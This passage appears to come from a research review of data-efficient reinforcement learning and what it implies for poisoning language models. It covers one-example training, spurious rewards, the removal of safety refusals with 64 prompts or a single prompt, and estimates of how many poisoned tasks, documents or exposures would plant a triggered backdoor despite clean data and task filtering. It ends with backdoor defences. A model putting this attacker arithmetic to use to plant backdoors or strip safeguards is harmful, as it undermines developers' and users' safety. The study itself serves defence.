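An attacker who supplies only tasks can strengthen only behaviour the model already shows occasionally, but very few tasks may be enough. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained a small model on a single maths problem. Its score on a standard maths test doubled, matching that of the same model trained on 1,209 problems. Other groups have since used reinforcement learning on 64 harmful prompts, and even on one, to remove models' refusals.

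### One problem copied 128 times

The main model was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a maths model from Alibaba with 1.5 billion parameters. To find a good single example, Wang and colleagues first trained the model for 500 steps on all 1,209 problems and recorded its success rate on each problem in every pass. They then ranked the problems by how much that rate had varied.

Each training batch in the experiment consisted of 128 copies of one problem. The model generated eight rollouts per copy, or 1,024 per step, for up to 2,000 steps. A 2,000-step run therefore produced about two million answers to the same problem.

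The top-ranked problem is about the pressure of wind on a sail, and it isn't hard. The untrained model usually got everything right up to the last step, taking the cube root of 2,048, which is about 12.70. The stored answer, 12.8, is slightly wrong. Of 128 sampled answers, 57.8% were 12.7 or 12.70 and only 6.3% were 12.8. At that rate, a group of eight rollouts has about a 41% chance of including a rewarded one, and a step with 128 groups is practically certain to include one. Before step 100, the model was already giving the stored answer almost every time.

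Training on the sail problem alone raised accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 36.0% to 72.8%. Training on a single geometry problem raised it to 73.6%, the same as training on all 1,209 problems. The next table shows average percentage accuracy on six maths tests, with the sail problem as the single example.

| Model | Before | One problem | 1,209 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
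| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.6 | 35.0 | 35.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.4 | 40.2 | 42.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 35.6 | 37.1 | 38.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.0 | 15.0 | 22.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.4 | 44.3 | 49.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5 | 19.0 | 19.8 |

Training on one problem improved the maths-trained Qwen models almost as much as training on the full set. It fell further short of the full set in the general Qwen model and the DeepSeek model. Llama gained little from training on either one problem or the full set.

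The choice of problem mattered less than the effort put into selecting it would suggest. Wang and colleagues tried 14 problems one at a time, and 12 of them raised MATH500 accuracy by 28 to 38 points, including some near the bottom of the ranking. The model almost never earned a reward on the other two, which had a wrong stored answer or were too difficult, and accuracy rose by only 18 and 9 points. Training on the geometry problem also helped outside mathematics, raising the score on ARC-Easy's science questions from 48.0% to 55.8%, while training on all 1,209 problems lowered it to 42.2%.

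These scores are somewhat inflated, because Wang and colleagues saved the model every 20 steps and used the test scores to choose which version to report. The comparison between training on one problem and training on 1,209 is more reliable, because they chose the version the same way in both cases.

### Improvement after the problem is solved

The average test score rose by another 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540 with the sail problem, and by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000 with the geometry problem. These gains are surprising because GRPO gets no learning signal from a group once every rollout in it is correct, so learning should have stopped soon after step 100.

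Wang and colleagues attribute this to an entropy bonus, a separate term in the training objective that encourages varied wording. The bonus keeps the model making occasional mistakes. If the model solves the problem 99.5% of the time, about 4% of groups contain at least one wrong rollout, or about five of the 128 groups in each step. A lone wrong rollout among eight has an advantage of −2.65, so these rare mistakes have a large effect. Without the bonus, the test score hardly improved after step 150. Adding it raised the average by 2.3 points, and sampling at a higher temperature added another 0.8.

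They guess that the one problem keeps experimentation in check, because the bonus pushes the model to try new ways of answering while the reward discourages those that spoil a solution it can already produce. They leave a rigorous explanation to later work.

After about 1,400 training steps on the sail problem, the model's solutions to it became gibberish in several languages, with the correct calculation mixed in. These answers still earned the reward because the final number was right. The model's solutions to the test problems remained readable and mostly correct.

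### How much of the gain is format

A maths model can fail a test because it never states a final answer in a format the checker can extract. To measure how much this mattered, Wang and colleagues trained on the sail problem again but rewarded any answer the checker could extract, right or wrong.

| Training of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH500 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0% | 17.6% |
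| Sail problem, reward for any readable answer | 65.4% | 29.2% |
| 1,209 problems, reward for any readable answer | 65.0% | 28.7% |
| Sail problem, reward for the stored answer | 72.8% | 35.0% |

The format reward alone produced about 80% of the gain on MATH500 and two thirds of the average gain. Training the model on 1,209 problems instead of one made no difference.

"Format" here includes finishing a response without getting stuck in repetition, as well as boxing the answer. The untrained model boxed an answer in only 60% of its MATH500 responses, and about 40% of its responses ended in repetition. Wang and colleagues used a second model to look for the correct answer anywhere in each response, boxed or not. It found one in 35.8% of responses before training and 74.6% near the end. In many cases the untrained model presumably got stuck before reaching an answer, since this check would have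 counted correct answers left unboxed. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct repeated itself in only about 2% of responses, which may partly explain why it had so little to gain.

Changing the stored answer of the sail problem gave similar results. With 12.7, the more accurate value, the model reached 73.4% on MATH500, about the same as with 12.8. With 4, which the model could learn to give, it reached 57.0%. With a large arbitrary number, it reached 64.4%, even though it never produced that number and so earned no reward. The entropy bonus explains most of the gain without reward, because 20 steps of training with the bonus alone raised accuracy to 63.4%. Longer training this way drove accuracy to zero, as the output became random.

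The gain from the correct answer also depended on the reasoning needed to reach it. When Wang and colleagues trained on only the last step of the sail problem, computing the cube root, the average reached 30.0%, barely above the average with the format reward.

They explain all this as elicitation, meaning that the model can already reason well and training makes it do so more often. They write that a single problem "provides almost no additional knowledge". Their most direct evidence comes from a test without training, in which they put the sail problem and a solution the model had written into the prompt of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The model's average score rose from 22.4% to 37.4%, a gain of 15.0 points. Training on the same problem raised it to 40.2%, a gain of 17.8 points.

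### Rewards that carry no information

If the training mostly brings out existing ability, it may not need an accurate reward. According to *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), Shao and colleagues found in *Spurious Rewards* (2025) that models such as Qwen2.5-Math improved substantially with random or incorrect rewards. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) takes three such rewards from their work. One gives each rollout a 1 or a 0 at random. Another rewards wrong answers instead of right ones. The third rewards rollouts that match the model's most common answer when that answer is wrong.

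A simple calculation shows why improvement under these rewards is surprising. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, describe the average learning signal as proportional to

*J* = 1 − *P*(a wrong answer passes) − *P*(a right answer fails)

A perfect checker has *J* = 1. A checker that flips a fair coin has *J* = 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so on average it shouldn't push the model towards right answers or away from them. Rewarding only wrong answers gives *J* = −1 and should make the model worse. If scores rise under either of the last two rewards, the cause must be something other than the information in the reward.

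One possible explanation is contamination. The model may have seen the test questions before, and training could make it recall stored answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* attributes unreliable results in this field to data contamination, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* describes the effect as the model switching from reasoning to memorised shortcuts. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* treats a question as leaked if the model gets it wrong before training and right afterwards. This test seems too loose, because a model that trailed off into repetition before training would also start answering questions it had never seen.

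*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) instead argues that updates from random rewards, combined with GRPO's clipping, mainly change how varied the model's output is. Its training data does not appear among the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math, so contaminated training problems are an unlikely explanation for its results, though the model may still have seen the test questions. The two accounts may hold for different models and tests, and neither requires the reward to teach the model any mathematics.

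Whether poor rewards do harm depends heavily on the model family. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment that reversed the rewards on a share of the questions. With 40% reversed, Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH500, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards, while Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%. No learning occurred at 50%, where *J* is 0, so uninformative rewards do not reliably raise scores.

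Wrong stored answers can be less damaging than reversed rewards, because a model that never produces the wrong number gets no reward and learns nothing from that task. When Wang and colleagues corrupted 60% of the stored answers at random, training on the 1,209 problems still brought the average to 34.6%, down from 35.9%. With 90% corrupted, it fell to 31.2%, below the 35.0% from training on the sail problem alone. Another study in Gupta and Joshi's survey used the model's own mistakes as stored answers, which the model can easily match, and accuracy on MATH500 fell by up to nine points. About one in six of those supposed mistakes were actually correct.

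### Whether one example is really enough

Later work supports the general finding but suggests that more examples are needed. In *Resource-Efficient Reinforcement for Reasoning Large Language Models via Dynamic One-Shot Policy Refinement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 8, 16, 128, 256 or 1,209 problems. Every run with at least 16 problems ended at nearly the same accuracy on two maths tests, while the run with eight scored lower.

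This is hard to reconcile with the finding that training on a single problem can match training on the full set. Selection may explain the difference, since Wang and colleagues highlighted the problems and checkpoints that worked best. In their tests of the 7-billion-parameter model, training on 16 random problems gave the same 40.2% average as training on the sail problem alone, and the 16 top-ranked problems gave 42.5%. They also concluded that using 16 problems made training more stable in several other models. Sixteen therefore seems a safer estimate than one of how many problems this kind of training needs.

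Zhang and colleagues also offer a theorem about how much data is needed. Under certain assumptions about the training, each update shrinks the expected gap to the best possible policy by a fixed fraction η, apart from some noise. If the gap starts at ε, it falls to ε′ once the number of updates *N* satisfies

(1 − η)^*N* ε ≤ ε′/2

With η = 0.01, for example, about 300 updates would cut the gap to a tenth. The number required grows only with the logarithm of ε/ε′, so a model that starts near its best needs few updates.

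This is a number of updates that suffices, although they call it a lower bound on the number of samples. It also does not cover repeating the same few problems, because the proof assumes that each update is, on average, in the direction that improves performance on the whole range of problems. Training on the sail problem 2,000 times does not guarantee such updates. The evidence that a handful of distinct problems is enough comes from the experiments.

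Their training method goes further and updates the model on only one problem per batch. The model first attempts each problem once. The method then chooses one problem, favouring those with variable past rewards and uncertain answers, and generates the full group of rollouts for it. With a batch of 128 and groups of eight, this takes 135 rollouts instead of 1,024. Zhang and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as a "capability activator", which is close to Wang and colleagues' explanation from a year earlier.

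### Removing refusals with 64 prompts

A model can also stop refusing without learning anything new. In *HarmRLVR*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) rewarded five models for complying with 64 harmful prompts, which came from a safety benchmark and covered 16 categories of harm. The models then complied with nearly every harmful request in two other collections.

The name is a little misleading, because a language model, Qwen3-8B, provided the reward by grading each answer on five levels from refusal to full compliance. The setup is therefore closer to that of Khursheed and colleagues, without their trigger or penalty.

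The test requests were the 520 in AdvBench and 300 from HEx-PHI. GPT-4o-mini rated the responses from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success. The results below are success percentages that give both collections equal weight, apparently with one response per request.

| Model | Before | After harmful SFT | After harmful reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 1.8 | 84.3 | 96.9 |
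| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.6 | 87.2 | 97.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.5 | 79.6 | 94.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 29.0 | 84.5 | 96.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.4 | 89.7 | 94.1 |
| Average | 8.9 | 85.0 | 96.0 |

The reported attack success rate of 96.01% is an accurate average of the published results. The DeepSeek model is a weaker example of lost safety training because, as Liu and colleagues note, it had no dedicated safety training.

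The advantage over SFT is less clear. The SFT models learned from responses that a model without safety restrictions wrote to the same 64 prompts, and they often kept disclaimers. A disclaimer can keep a mostly harmful response from getting the top score. On the five-point scale, the average was 4.81 after SFT and 4.94 after reinforcement learning, a much smaller gap than 85% to 96%. The training judge also used the same descriptions of each level as the test judge, so reinforcement learning, unlike SFT, directly rewarded almost exactly what the test measured.

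Liu and colleagues tuned both methods, choosing the version of each that gave the most harmful answers. They also compared GPT-4o-mini's ratings with human ratings of 50 responses, and the two agreed well (kappa 0.825). There is little doubt about the large rise from 8.9%.

In tests on Llama 3, as few as 10 prompts produced most of the effect. The attack success rate was 89.1% with 10 prompts, 91.4% with 20 and 98.2% with 314. Training on 64 prompts for 100 passes gives 6,400 exposures, and with four rollouts per exposure the model generates 25,600 answers. The Qwen3 run used 200 passes and 16 rollouts per prompt on each pass, which produced about 205,000 answers.

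Raising the number of rollouts from four to 16 increased the attack success rate (ASR) on Qwen3 from 84.0% to 94.1%, but made almost no difference on Llama 3. The extra rollouts presumably made Qwen3's rare lapses easier to find.

Reinforcement learning mostly preserved the models' general abilities. Llama 3's accuracy on ordinary classification and maths tasks rose from 78.3% to 80.9% after reinforcement learning, but fell to 66.1% after SFT. But Llama 3.1 lost about six points after reinforcement learning, so the claim that the method preserves general capabilities does not hold for every model.

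Liu and colleagues tried to repair the compromised Llama 3 by reversing the reward, training it on the same 64 prompts but rewarding refusals. Its ASR stayed above 96%, and its score for general helpfulness dropped from 7.7 to 2.7 out of 10. They see a basic asymmetry between breaking safety training and restoring it. A simpler explanation for part of the result is that the compromised model almost never refused, so there were few refusals to reinforce. The DeepSeek model still refused many requests, and the same reward cut its ASR from 29.1% to 0.4%.

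### The same effect from a single prompt

Microsoft (2026) reports an even smaller training set of one prompt, a request for a false news story. Its researchers used GRP-Obliteration, a similar method that gives higher scores to answers that carry out a harmful request more directly than to cautious ones. The single prompt was enough to remove the safety training of 15 models, including gpt-oss-20b and several Gemma and DeepSeek models. According to TechInformed, the models ranged from 7 to 20 billion parameters, and the change spread to other categories of harm in SorryBench, a set of requests that models should refuse.

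One would expect that spread if the model refuses many kinds of request largely out of a single habit. Rewarding it for not refusing one prompt would then make it less likely to refuse others, much as training on one sail problem taught Qwen to finish its answers to many kinds of maths problems.

### Few examples, but no clean data and no trigger

Each of these small training sets was the only data used in its run. The sail problem had 256,000 exposures in 2,000 steps, whereas it would have had only about 210 over the same number of steps in the run on all 1,209 problems. The training needed little variety, but there was a lot of it. A handful of poisoned tasks in a large clean dataset would get far fewer exposures, so these results do not show how many poisoned tasks an attacker would need.

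These experiments also lack a trigger. In them, practice on geometry improved algebra, and training on a prompt about false news weakened refusals on unrelated subjects. Such broad effects could make it hard to confine a planted behaviour to triggered prompts, because a few triggered tasks might make the model more compliant even without the trigger. Guo and colleagues saw little sign of this when they trained on their 200 poisoned tasks alone, though their trigger was unusually long and distinctive.

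## How many poisoned tasks an attacker needs

An attacker who supplies tasks usually contributes only a small part of the training set. Guo and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on how many tasks such an attacker needs. They held the number of poisoned tasks constant and varied the number of clean tasks, and the attack success rate (ASR) stayed about the same at every training set size they tried.

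### The same number of tasks in larger training sets

The main runs show the effect with three sizes of clean dataset and with no clean data. The table gives averages over five models, with eight attempts allowed per request.

| Subject | Clean tasks | Poison rate in the mixture | ASR, 200 poisoned tasks alone | ASR, mixed with clean tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 8,000 | 2.4% | 69.2% | 70.9% |
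| Code | 10,000 | 2.0% | 67.7% | 69.3% |
| Science | 13,000 | 1.5% | 65.6% | 66.8% |

Mixing in the clean tasks cut the poison rate from 100% to around 2%, and the attack success rate (ASR) rose slightly, with increases in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and subject. Science has the largest dataset and the lowest ASR, but it also had the lowest ASR when training used only the poisoned tasks, so dataset size is probably not the reason.

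The largest of the three clean datasets is only 1.6 times the size of the smallest. The results are therefore better evidence of how zero clean tasks differs from thousands than of how thousands differs from millions.

Guo and colleagues write that the attack requires only 200 poisoned tasks. All their exact results for the attack use that number, so 200 can be enough, but fewer might also work. Scaling down from 200 is a risky way to estimate the minimum because backdoors sometimes appear abruptly. For example, Boisvert and colleagues' agents went from almost never leaking data to almost always leaking it when the number of poisoned demonstrations rose from 80 to 100.

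### Why clean tasks need not dilute the poison

The 200 poisoned tasks had 1,000 exposures in total, but each had only five, which gave 40 rollouts per task. Adding clean tasks doesn't change these numbers if the developer still makes five passes.

Suppose a dataset has *M* poisoned and *N* clean tasks, and training makes *P* passes in batches of *B* tasks. On average, poisoned tasks make up *M*/(*N* + *M*) of each batch, and the run has *P*(*N* + *M*)/*B* batches. Multiplying the two gives the total amount of poison, measured in full batches:

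*M*/(*N* + *M*) × *P*(*N* + *M*)/*B* = *MP*/*B*

The total amount of poison in training doesn't depend on the number of clean tasks, because adding clean tasks reduces the poisoned share of each batch but increases the number of batches in the same proportion. In the maths run, with 256 tasks per batch, the total is 200 × 5/256, or about four full batches of poison. Spread over 160 batches, that would be about six poisoned tasks per batch.

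This is only approximate, since training software usually rescales updates in ways that depend on the rest of the batch. It also assumes that the clean tasks don't train the model against the planted behaviour. That is reasonable for maths problems, which have little to do with refusing harmful requests, but less so if the developer mixes in safety training. The model learned Khursheed and colleagues' backdoor more slowly when the rest of the training rewarded good conduct, so the content of the clean data may matter more than the amount.

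The result also depends on whether the developer fixes the number of passes through the dataset or the number of updates. Suppose the developer trains for 160 batches of 256 tasks, whatever the size of the dataset. With 8,000 clean tasks, the 200 poisoned tasks get 1,000 exposures in total. With 100,000 clean tasks, the run ends before finishing half a pass, and the poisoned tasks get only about 82. To get back to 1,000, the attacker would need about 2,500 poisoned tasks, which is again 2.4% of the dataset. The poison rate therefore matters when the number of updates is fixed, but Guo and colleagues fixed the number of passes, in which case the number of poisoned tasks matters instead.

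The paper doesn't specify whether its batch size of 256 counts tasks or rollouts. If it counts tasks, the 200 poisoned tasks alone would not fill one batch, and five passes would give only about five batches, which seems too few for so large an effect. If it counts rollouts, a batch holds 32 tasks, the poison-only run has about 31 batches, and roughly 55% of the batches in the mixed maths run contain at least one poisoned task. The total exposure to poisoned tasks is the same either way.

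### One example and one poisoned task

Training uses the single sail problem in Wang and colleagues' experiment very differently from a single poisoned task in a large dataset.

| Task | Distinct tasks of this kind | Exposures per task | Rollouts per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned task, Guo and colleagues | 200 | 5 | 40 |
| Harmful prompt on Llama 3, Liu and colleagues | 64 | 100 | 400 |
| Sail problem after 100 steps, Wang and colleagues | 1 | 12,800 | 102,400 |
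| Sail problem after 2,000 steps, Wang and colleagues | 1 | 256,000 | 2,048,000 |

The success of one-example training doesn't imply that an attacker could succeed with one poisoned task, because the single example gets far more training. One step of training on the sail problem produces over 25 times as many rollouts as a poisoned task gets in the whole run, and all 200 poisoned tasks together produce fewer rollouts than eight such steps. The sail problem also fills every batch, whereas a single poisoned task would appear in five batches of the maths run, taking one of the 256 places in each.

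An attacker could need fewer poisoned tasks when training makes many passes over a small dataset. Wang and colleagues' run used each of its 1,209 problems about 210 times, so five poisoned tasks would have had about 1,050 exposures, slightly more than the 1,000 that the 200 tasks had in five passes. If only the total number of exposures matters, the attacker would need five poisoned tasks in such a run instead of 200. None of these experiments tested this.

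Some evidence suggests that variety is not the main obstacle. Liu and colleagues removed most of Llama 3's refusals with 10 harmful prompts. That would be 1,000 exposures if they made 100 passes over the prompts, as they did with 64 prompts. Microsoft did it with one prompt. Khursheed and colleagues planted their maths-style backdoor with 960 exposures to triggered harmful prompts. The similar totals are partly a coincidence, because these experiments did not test how few exposures would be enough. In all of them except Guo's, a judge directly rewarded the harmful answers.

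An attack with only five poisoned tasks would also be more fragile. Two of the 14 problems that Wang and colleagues tried individually almost never produced a reward. A few such failures hardly matter among 200 poisoned tasks, but they could remove much of the training signal if there are only five. The model might also learn to comply with those five requests, or similar ones, rather than with any request that contains the trigger. Training on harmful prompts without a trigger avoids this problem because the model doesn't have to learn when to comply.

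### Fifty examples to imitate, or 200 tasks to solve

An attacker who can supply answers for the model to imitate needs fewer examples, at least for the kind of request in the training data. Guo and colleagues compared their attack on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with backdoors planted in the same model by supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In the table, the familiar requests are ordinary harmful questions, and the unfamiliar ones are the tool-use and malware tasks of AgentHarm and RedCode-G. General ability is the average score on four tests of mathematics and knowledge. All figures are percentages.

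| Training | ASR, familiar requests | ASR, unfamiliar requests | Clean safety | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9 | 21.7 | 33.6 | 45.6 |
| SFT, 50 examples | 67.4 | 27.4 | 29.3 | 44.5 |
| SFT, 100 examples | 76.6 | 32.8 | 27.6 | 43.2 |
| SFT, 200 examples | 78.8 | 38.9 | 25.5 | 42.7 |
| RLVR, 200 tasks | 68.9 | 81.9 | 32.1 | 45.5 |

On familiar requests, 50 SFT examples did about as well as 200 poisoned tasks. One reason is that an SFT example contains the whole harmful response, and the model learns from every token in it. A pass-or-fail reward, by contrast, conveys at most one bit per rollout, so eight rollouts of a poisoned task convey at most eight bits.

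On unfamiliar requests, however, the poisoned tasks did better, and even 200 SFT examples were less than half as effective. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the model memorising particular prompt-response pairs during SFT. An attacker who wants a general jailbreak might therefore need more SFT examples than RLVR tasks, although the comparison stops at 200 SFT examples.

Poisoning human feedback worked least well. Guo and colleagues used Rando and Tramèr's method to poison 5% of a set of preference conversations, but the corrupted reward model's signal was too weak to change the target model much. In the dataset Rando and Tramèr used, 5% would be about 2,100 conversations, ten times the number of poisoned RLVR tasks.

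The comparison has several confounds. The SFT and human-feedback backdoors used a single invented word as the trigger, whereas the RLVR trigger is a long prompt that weakens refusals somewhat even before training. This could inflate the RLVR result, especially on unfamiliar requests, and it is unclear whether the untrained model's 21.7% was measured with the long prompt. The SFT runs also trained only a small set of added weights, with a learning rate of 0.0002, while the RLVR runs used 0.000001. These rates aren't directly comparable across such different methods, but either method might do better or worse with a different rate.

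All of the models in this comparison were supposedly trained on poisoned data alone. The SFT data therefore contained many harmful responses and no refusals, which may be why clean safety fell by eight points. A real attacker's examples would usually be mixed with the developer's own safety data. The numbers may also come from more than one experiment. The starting ASR of 13.9% is the 7-billion-parameter model's figure in the main results, where the 3-billion-parameter model starts at 12.1%, and the RLVR model's clean safety of 32.1 matches the run that mixed poisoned and clean maths tasks. These discrepancies are too small to change the ranking, but they make the near-tie between 50 examples and 200 tasks less precise than it looks.

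### A near-constant number in pretraining

The evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share is stronger outside reinforcement learning. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They increased the amount of training text in proportion to model size, usually to about 20 tokens per parameter. They then mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger.

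Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models of every size they tested, but 100 were not. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest one. The researchers measured success by the increase in perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict, after the trigger. An increase of 50 already meant noticeably degraded text, and the poisoned models showed increases of more than 200. The backdoor emerged after a similar number of poisoned documents in large and small models, though the large ones had trained on far more clean text by then.

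They suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset the dilution. More clean text had little effect even when the model stayed the same size. In a separate experiment, they taught a model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger, starting from versions already trained on 35,000, 71,000 or 142,000 batches of clean text. Four fully poisoned batches were enough each time.

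Their fine-tuning experiments are closer to the attack on RLVR, because the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for one pass and varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The attack success rate depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo behaved similarly. For every poisoned example, the training data also contained a plain harmful request with a refusal, so the models still refused harmful requests without the trigger. Guo and colleagues' SFT comparison included no such refusals, so it could not properly test whether a model would keep refusing when the trigger was absent.

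An attacker may need fewer poisoned tasks if they are spread over more batches. When up to half of a batch was poisoned, Souly and colleagues needed more poisoned examples to reach the same ASR than when the examples were more spread out. They think the model has to take a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned data, so packing many examples into one step wastes some of them. This might explain why 200 poisoned RLVR tasks had an ASR 1.5 points higher on average when mixed with clean tasks, where they affected many more batches, than when used alone. A difference that small could have other causes.

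The pretraining result does not carry over to RLVR without qualification. A poisoned document always pushes the model towards the attacker's text. A poisoned RLVR task pushes only when its rollouts get different rewards. If the chance that a rollout earns the reward is *p*, a group of eight gives a signal with probability

1 − *p*⁸ − (1 − *p*)⁸

When a model complies and solves the problem half the time (*p* = 0.5), almost every exposure is useful. At the start, about 570 of 1,000 exposures would be useful if *p* is 0.1, and about 77 if *p* is 0.01. Each success raises *p*, so these figures apply only while the model has barely changed. They suggest that an attacker could need several times as many tasks for a model with more thorough safety training.

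Model size may also matter. With 200 poisoned tasks, the ASR averaged over the three subjects was 73.6% for the Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters, 64.4% for the 7-billion model and 62.5% for the 14-billion model. The decline appeared in each subject. Three models from one family can't establish a trend, and the smallest could be unusual, since most of the drop occurs between 3 and 7 billion parameters. No RLVR study has tested a range of sizes comparable to Souly and colleagues', and the largest model that Guo and colleagues attacked is small by current standards.

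### Tiny rates in game and robot agents

Research on reinforcement learning outside language models reports much lower poison rates. *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) planted backdoors in agents for video games, robot navigation, simulated driving and stock trading while poisoning less than 0.05% of the agents' observations. *BadRL* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports nearly 100% success after poisoning 0.003% of the training steps, compared with 0.025% for an earlier method.

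These rates can still amount to hundreds or thousands of poisoned steps, because such agents often train for millions of steps. In a run of 10 million, 0.003% is 300 steps and 0.05% is 5,000. The units also differ, since one step in a game is a single observation and action, while one exposure of a poisoned RLVR task involves eight complete answers.

These attackers also have far more access. In *SleeperNets*, the attacker has broken into the system that runs the training. After each episode, the attacker adds the trigger to a few observations and changes their rewards. A fixed bonus for the action the attacker wants is not always enough, because an agent that plans ahead may give up the bonus to earn more later. Rathbun and colleagues therefore adjust the reward to cancel the effect of later rewards, which makes that action the best choice in every triggered situation. They also change the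 preceding reward so that the agent's ordinary behaviour remains the best choice when the trigger is absent.

Cui and colleagues reduce the amount of poison needed by using it selectively. Their attacker estimates how much future reward the agent would lose by taking the wrong action and poisons only the moments when the loss is large. In the stronger version of the attack, the attacker can also replace the agent's action during training, so the agent doesn't have to try the wanted action by itself. Poisoned RLVR tasks are limited by the need for the model to produce the wanted behavior by itself, which an attacker can also avoid by controlling machines that submit finished rollouts. Even when the attacker can't replace actions, a game agent will try most of them by accident because it chooses from a fairly short list, whereas a language model has to produce a whole harmful answer together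 with a correct result.

An attacker who does not change the rewards more closely resembles someone who supplies tasks. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) describes such an attacker, who plants a backdoor through the simulator in which a robot trains. Its tests on a simulated hopping robot used poison rates from 0.25% to 2%. The lowest rate is at least five times the upper limit in *SleeperNets*, and the highest is close to the rates in Guo and colleagues' runs. The robot's ordinary performance did not decline steadily as the rate rose. The tasks and methods differ too much to attribute the higher rates solely to leaving the rewards unchanged.

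The amount of poisoning an attacker needs can also depend on the training problem itself. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who can change rewards only to a limited extent and wants to teach an agent a chosen policy. It derives necessary and sufficient conditions for the attack to succeed in linear Markov decision processes, where rewards and transitions depend linearly on known features. Some of these problems are hard to attack even when the agent uses a standard algorithm with no defences. The theory doesn't cover language models trained on poisoned tasks, but it is a reason to doubt that any single number, whether 200 tasks or 250 documents, would apply to every model and every planted behaviour.

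### How the choice of tasks changes exposure

The arithmetic so far assumes that training uses every task equally often. Many systems don't, because the model learns nothing from tasks it always or never solves. None of these experiments varied task selection, so its effect on an attack can only be inferred.

Suppose half of the clean tasks in the maths run give uniform groups, while nearly all of the poisoned ones give mixed groups. A system that replaces uniform groups, as *DAPO* does, would draw about 500 tasks to fill a batch of 256. If the developer fixes the number of updates, the poisoned tasks come up about twice as often, and their 1,000 exposures become about 2,000. If the developer fixes the number of passes, the exposures stay at 1,000 and the number of updates falls. The filter doesn't change the balance between poisoned and clean signals within an update, because the groups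 it removes would have contributed no signal.

Removing tasks before training could hurt the attacker much more. A developer might run the starting model eight times on each task and permanently drop those it never solves. If each rollout had a 5% chance of solving a poisoned task, about 68 of the 200 poisoned tasks would remain, compared with about 15 at a 1% chance and nearly all at 30%. Guo and colleagues chose tasks that gave varied results on other models, which probably makes them more likely to pass such a test. The attack was weaker without that selection step, which suggests that it depends on tasks that provide a learning signal early in training.

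Some systems go further and favour tasks that the model solves about half of the time. A poisoned task that starts with a low success rate would get little weight at first, more as the model learned to comply, and less again once it nearly always complied. The attack would therefore speed up in the middle of training. A schedule that moves from easy tasks to difficult ones would delay the attack, and a run that stopped early might never reach the poisoned tasks.

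Of the data-efficient training methods, those that shrink the dataset could help an attacker most. Wang and colleagues rank tasks by how much the model's success rate varies during training. A working poisoned task would rank high, since its success rate climbs from low to nearly perfect as the model learns to comply. If a developer used the ranking to cut 8,200 tasks to 1,000 and all 200 poisoned tasks stayed in, the poison rate would rise from 2.4% to 20%. The developer would probably also make more passes over the smaller dataset, so the model would see each poisoned task more often. But a person can read 1,000 prompts in a few days, and a harmful request attached to one in five maths problems would be hard to miss.

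## Finding and removing a backdoor after training

A developer who never read the training prompts, or who downloaded the finished model from someone else, has to look for a backdoor in the model itself. Ordinary tests help little. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a small model that names capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong one. If the prompt starts with a certain phrase, the model agrees with the user's suggestion. Its accuracy without the phrase stays at about 88%, so a tester would have to guess the phrase to notice anything wrong.

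Researchers have proposed many ways to find or remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger, but usually test them on models that learned the backdoor by imitating given answers. Guo and colleagues, however, tried four defences on the backdoor they had planted through RLVR, as well as on SFT backdoors in the same model.

### Four defences against two kinds of backdoor

Two of the defences only add text to the prompt. Self-Reminder follows the user's request with a sentence telling the model to refuse anything harmful. RPO (robust prompt optimization) adds 20 tokens after the system prompt. An automated search picks these tokens by repeatedly finding the jailbreak that currently works best and adjusting the tokens to make a refusal more likely.

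CleanGen intervenes while the suspect model is generating text. It runs a second model, one without the same backdoor, on the same text and compares the probabilities the two models give each token. If the suspect model's probability is many times higher, CleanGen replaces the token with the second model's choice and generation continues.

CROW retrains the suspect model on 100 clean examples. It slightly distorts the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model, as a trigger might, and trains the model to keep its internal state similar from one layer to the next. The theory is that a backdoor works by amplifying a small signal as it passes through the layers.

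The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on HarmBench for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, as a percentage, apparently with eight attempts per request. The figures without a defence may also include requests from outside HarmBench.

| Training | No defence | RPO | Self-Reminder | CleanGen | CROW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9 | 13.2 | 12.8 | 13.5 | 13.0 |
| SFT, 50 examples | 67.4 | 62.0 | 53.5 | 19.5 | 16.0 |
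| SFT, 200 examples | 78.8 | 77.5 | 68.0 | 28.5 | 23.5 |
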